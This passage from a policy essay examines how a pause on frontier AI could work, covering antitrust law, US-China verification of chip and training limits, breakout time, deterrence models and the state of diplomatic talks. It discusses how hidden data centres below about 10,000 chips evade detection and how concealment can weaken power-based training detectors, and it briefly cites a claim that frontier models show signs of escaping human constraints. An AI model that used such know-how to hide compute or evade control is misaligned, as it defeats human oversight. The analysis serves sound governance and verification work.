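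OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, by contrast, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes some sense for one company, because its caution achieves less if customers can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. If every company had such a clause, though, the least careful developer could lower everyone's standards, whether or not it had joined an agreement to slow down.

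Companies can also hold an agreement together by threatening to lower their own standards if a rival does, as in the two-company example. For this to work, an outside party should decide whether a rival has broken the rules, and the companies should restore their standards once it complies again. A clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements is a much weaker arrangement.

The companies' delays in 2026 show that they will give up some competitive advantage without a deal. But these delays lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. The delays are therefore poor evidence that a company would hold back for a year while its rivals continued, especially since investors have put so much money into AI that, by Axios' count, about 40% of the stock market depends on it.

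### Why a pause could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat some agreements, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. A pause might fall into this category because it is an agreement not to develop or release products.

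Felstead, who studies competition law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies it to Alaga and Schuett's proposals. Purely voluntary pauses carry little legal risk because they involve no agreement. A contract between companies to pause is the riskiest. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

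Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. Even so, a company could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages if it lost.

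Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that a court would view a collective promise to slow capability development very differently from a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. The joint investment is legally safer, but it lacks the collective promise that solves the prisoner's dilemma. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* considers a professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, that would forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Such a ban might qualify for the rule of reason if it did not directly affect prices or output, but that condition is hard to meet if the purpose is to stop companies from building certain products.

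European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Loupia cites the European Commission's fine on carmakers that had agreed to hold back cleaner emissions technology. AI companies would instead be trying to make their products safer, but the case shows that regulators can punish rivals for limiting technical development as well as for fixing prices.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the chief executives' public statements were part of an illegal deal that makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination, but they don't object to any company slowing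 down by itself. In November, a judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### What governments would have to supply

The uncertainty already affects ordinary safety work. Just Security describes company lawyers who can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about a security problem. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination are allowed.

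Regulators could clarify fairly quickly which kinds of cooperation they would challenge under antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Companies can also ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI, but many wanted guidance or letters of this kind. Guidance would help companies share test results and warnings, but it would do less for a pause, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

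Congress could give companies firmer protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Schiff and Banks, addresses how competition law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed by Representative Latta, would go further and also protect information exchanged solely to coordinate delays meant to reduce security risks.

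An exemption would be politically difficult to get. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin work. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Their suspicion is reasonable, since industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

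Felstead would prefer a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses specified capability thresholds. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. They would not have to negotiate limits with rivals or trust rivals to keep to them, and the law could give evaluators the right to report violations promptly. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. A US law would also leave Chinese companies free to race unless their government imposed similar limits.

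## What the United States and China would have to agree and verify

If China imposed similar limits, each government would want proof that the other's companies were complying. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the American laboratories behind most frontier training runs, and Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as their Chinese counterparts. If that list is roughly right, the two governments would have to restrain about nine companies.

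Fithian and Holliday, who helped design the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that they study only the case in which both governments want to pause if each can check that the other complies. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, and that this might get China interested, but he wants both countries in the agreement for the full ten years.

### The American lead

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The lead has hardly changed since. Finke cites a 2026 figure from Epoch AI of around seven months, within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months. The gap in hardware is much wider. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them, or 5.5%, to China.

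A seven-month lead could last longer than seven months, because Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to learn. Let u be the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Then

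catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so China would need about 14 months to close a seven-month gap. If Chinese companies did all the research themselves, it would take seven months. The 80% is not a measurement. It is derived from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take about a year, so the formula explains that guess but is not separate evidence for it. On either figure, the United States would lose its lead if it paused alone for anything close to ten years.

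### How large a violation would have to be

No inspector could catch every violation, so negotiators would first have to decide which ones matter. Fithian says that a project the size of the GPT-6 Astra run (more than 100,000 chips for four to six months) would be very hard to hide.

The next table shows how long smaller clusters would need to do a job that takes 100,000 of the same chips five months. The middle column summarises what Koopmanschap and Barten say about detection.

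| Chips in a hidden cluster | How easily others could find it | Time to repeat the Astra run | Time with methods ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, even deliberately | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless someone conceals it | 4 years | 5 months |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building | 42 years | 4 years |

Data centres get much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. One of that size draws some 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, both unusual for such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the threshold comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also can't rule out that a determined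 state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

More efficient algorithms would make a pause harder to verify, as the last column shows. At present, a cluster small enough to escape notice is too slow to repeat the Astra run in any useful time. If methods became ten times as efficient, a concealed cluster of 10,000 chips could do it in five months. By Ho's best guess, methods currently improve that much in about a year, though a shortage of chips would slow that progress.

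The difficulty of detecting violations also depends on the legal limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training above a set amount of compute, which ranges from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10^27 in two others. Under the highest limit, inspectors would only have to catch projects on the scale of today's frontier. Under MIRI's limit, a violator could need only a few dozen chips, which no known method would reliably find.

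### Verifying chip production

For the first restriction, a state would have to show that each of its advanced chip factories had either closed or was making only permitted chips, and that every new AI chip went to a registered site. This looks feasible because the industry depends on so few suppliers. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier chip factories are too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today.

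*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds an earlier check, at the chip design stage. Chip designers need specialised software from companies such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which could help make sure that only approved projects use it. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart to see what they can do.

These checks would remain useful even if dangerous AI came to need far fewer chips, because inspectors would still be tracking each chip. The weak point would be factories in a country that refused inspection, though other countries could withhold equipment from them.

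### Finding the chips already sold

Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15%. It looked only for large sites with good public records, so governments could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that closer investigation would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is ten times the Astra estimate. Most of them are probably scattered among many owners, but a rival government couldn't assume so.

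Smuggling makes the records less reliable. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that American export controls govern sales but do not verify where the chips end up. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At the 2025 price MIRI gives, about $31,000 each, that would buy up to 32,000 H100s. In the criminal cases *5G CATS* describes, investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

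*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines better ways to check whether chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. Governments could introduce these methods in about a year. The American export control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. The methods are meant for export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald note that they could also help monitor an international agreement.

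### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors had found a data centre, its owner would have to show that no forbidden model was being trained there. The most reliable way to check this today is also the most intrusive. Inspectors would have continuous access to the building, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. *The Closing Window* treats this as a last resort, because the country would lose the economic value of running existing models.

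Researchers are trying to make the checks less intrusive. During a training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so their power use has a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter outside the chips picks up this rhythm even when the operator says the chips are only running finished models. It caught most disguised training runs within a day, when a five-month run would be less than 1% complete. Many attempts at concealment failed, but at least one kind weakened the detector.

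Another advantage of a power meter is that inspectors would not need to see a company's code, data or customers' conversations. But the meter would miss the inference that developers run as part of their work on a new model.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) shows how early this research is. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200 in a laboratory. They consist of five-second recordings, 930 of them genuine and 680 designed to mislead the classifier. Nobody can yet assume that a method tested this way will work in a building with 100,000 chips and an owner who wants it to fail. An agreement that came into force next year would have to depend mainly on people in the building.

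### Verifying restrictions on research

Research is the hardest of the three to verify because useful experiments can be small. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep the equivalent of 16 without monitoring, so much of the research it is meant to stop could be done on that hardware.

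Scher catalogues 28 ways to check for or discourage forbidden research. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects from offenders, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at inspected facilities.

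Known AI companies are easier to watch. Full-time auditors could work inside them, just as American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI software could search a company's code for forbidden experiments and report only suspicious findings, keeping the company's other secrets private. Scher admits that inspectors would have trouble proving that the software had examined everything, and that it might be open to manipulation.

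He suggests that inspectors review the code of every training run on the monitored clusters, which would partly make up for the difficulty of finding small experiments. A secret group might discover a better method on a few chips, but it would probably need a large cluster to make full use of it. By reviewing the code, inspectors could spot methods that nobody had used before the agreement. This would not stop the discovery, but it would keep the group from using it on most of the world's chips.

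A ban would also deter many people who could break it without being caught. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because companies would stop paying for it and most researchers obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it would not apply to a government that ran a secret programme.

AI agents could undo much of this, because a state that used them for secret research would need few experts who might reveal it. Governments would at least face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI agents than to monitoring people. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the biggest problem for research restrictions, so even a ban on research depends on finding the chips.

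### What this implies for the order

| Restriction | What a state would have to show | Methods ready now or soon | Methods still in development | Likely confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Closed or inspected factories, and a record of every new chip | Factory inspections, shipping records, satellite images | Location checks that withstand tampering | High |
| Large training runs | Registered chips and open data centres | On-site inspectors, company records, switching chips off | Power meters and other ways to recognise training from outside | High for large known sites, low for small hidden ones |
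| Research | That nobody is working on forbidden methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Automated review of code and of work by AI agents | Low |

Each check relies on the ones above it. Inspectors can't verify what training happens on chips they haven't found, or look for forbidden experiments there. A staged pause should therefore begin with a register of chips and control of the factories that make them, then limit large training runs, and rely on research restrictions last.

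This supports only part of the 2023 commenter's proposed order. Both orders start with chips, but the commenter would have stopped algorithmic progress before scaling. The two rivals would then have to trust the restriction they can verify least while both continue to train larger models. Governments could still start some of the research measures on the first day, such as whistleblower channels and interviews, which need no new technology and would also help to find hidden chips.

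### Breakout time

Finding a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond before the cheat has built the forbidden AI. An agreement protects its members as long as

time to detect cheating + time to respond < breakout time

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies this to a cheater with a milder goal, reaching the leader's frozen frontier. A cheater that would need 12 months to get there at the start of the pause would need only 8.6 months a year later. If inspectors need ten months to detect the cheating, they would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

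Having fewer chips would lengthen breakout time. A country with a quarter as many chips would need four times as long for a training run of a given size. Research would slow less, to about half its speed on the model's assumptions. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, MIRI thinks a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The hardwired pause would also lengthen breakout time, but by less than that.

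Breakout time also depends on which models an agreement permits. A country that can use a very capable model to write code and run experiments starts closer to the forbidden AI and gets there faster. Two agreements with the same limit on chips could therefore have very different breakout times.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took this approach, with limits on uranium enrichment meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Negotiators on AI would need a wider margin because nobody can measure how close anyone is to building a dangerous model, whereas inspectors can weigh enriched uranium. If negotiators aimed for three years and overestimated the margin by a factor of three, they would still have one year.

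### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect to make cheating a bad bet. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and both are back in the race. With a probability q of discovery in time, cheating is worth

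1 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q)

on average. This is less than 2.5 once q exceeds about 32%.

At this level of monitoring, however, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared even one secret superintelligence would want that chance to be much lower. Reducing it to 10% would require inspectors to make discoveries about six times as often, and in this example the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

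Shrinking breakout time causes a similar problem. As the months pass, inspectors have less time to find a violation, so both countries have to pay for more monitoring. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, neither country would sign. A verified commitment to do the same amount of safety research extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5.

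The model's payoffs are invented, so its dates are not a sound basis for planning. The pattern is more believable, and it strongly supports restricting chips, because the agreement in the model weakens only because computing power keeps growing.

### Penalties and rewards

The United States and China could hardly use the military penalties in MIRI's draft against each other, so the main penalty either could impose would be ending the agreement. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, argues that this could be enough to deter either side, because governments, like the two companies in the earlier example, may lose much more later than they gain by cheating now. It concedes that policymakers in both countries may be too impatient for this to work.

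Finke describes a stronger arrangement, in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any of them could stop AI development in another country by withholding its key, so a government that discovered cheating could act at once, without sanctions or missiles. But each government would also be giving its rival a way to stop its AI development, which the rival might use in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. The risk would be smaller if the keys controlled only the clusters that can train frontier models, and not ordinary inference. Finke hopes for such a system but assumes that it won't exist, in which case a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

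Other countries would need their own reasons to join. Several own essential parts of the chip supply chain and would have to give up sales. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if that fails. They expect most states to follow if the United States and China agree. This is plausible for countries that depend on either of them for chips, but less certain for a country that already has a large stock.

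### What arms control suggests

American officials assessing how to verify the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation would matter militarily, and having a response ready in time. Work on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on the first. According to Scher, arms treaties since the 1970s have forbidden the parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance. An AI agreement could easily copy that rule, which would make any attempt to conceal a data centre a violation in itself.

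The Chemical Weapons Convention has stricter inspection rules than MIRI's draft, under which either leading country could block an inspection on its own territory. Any member of the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. But no member has ever used this right, so there is no evidence of how a great power would respond to such a demand.

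Critics of an AI treaty often point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. It argues that most American allies didn't build one because they expected the United States to defend them, and that the treaty had little to do with their decision. We can't tell from this count how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. Still, the point about allies supports MIRI's idea of offering security to states that join. For the United States and China, START is the closer comparison, because both parties to it already had the weapons and each wanted the other to stop building more.

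*Agreements Have a Clock* cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. AI inspections pose the same problem, since inspectors could take a company's best methods back to a rival. Power meters and automated code review are promising mainly because they could reveal less than inspections would.

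### Where the two governments stand

China's public warnings about AI became stronger during 2026, but its government has not endorsed a pause. In July, President Xi Jinping said the world must ensure that AI is "always under human control". The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) notes that he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in the same speech. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

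Amodei's September essay probably did little to ease that fear, because it said a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Gao Wen's reply that development comes first and the Global Times' complaint about monopolies were consistent with that official line. Four days before the essay, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless.

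By November, the language had changed somewhat. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng. Such standards could eventually give Chinese regulators the records that an agreement would need. Neither the essay nor the planned legislation commits China to limiting computing power.

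Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year.

Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to keep the American lead, but his administration is talking to China. At their May summit in Beijing, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The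 Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reported in November that the leaders had agreed on human control of military "SI", the administration's preferred name for AI. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of the announced measures would limit chips, training or research. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left unclear who would staff the alert channel and what would happen after an alert. The channel would carry only what each government chose to report, but a pause would require a way to detect activity that a government wanted to hide.

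Carlsmith thinks the hard questions about restraining AI are mostly about practical feasibility, especially between countries, though he notes that political will could change dramatically. The Center for American Progress argues that an agreement would need self-interest on both sides and no particular trust, but that important groups may not work on the idea until one of the governments shows interest. The Institute for Progress would use the existing dialogue to start preparing verification measures. For example, the two governments could test the same outside power meter at one civilian data centre in each country without agreeing to a pause. Each would learn whether the other would let inspectors in.
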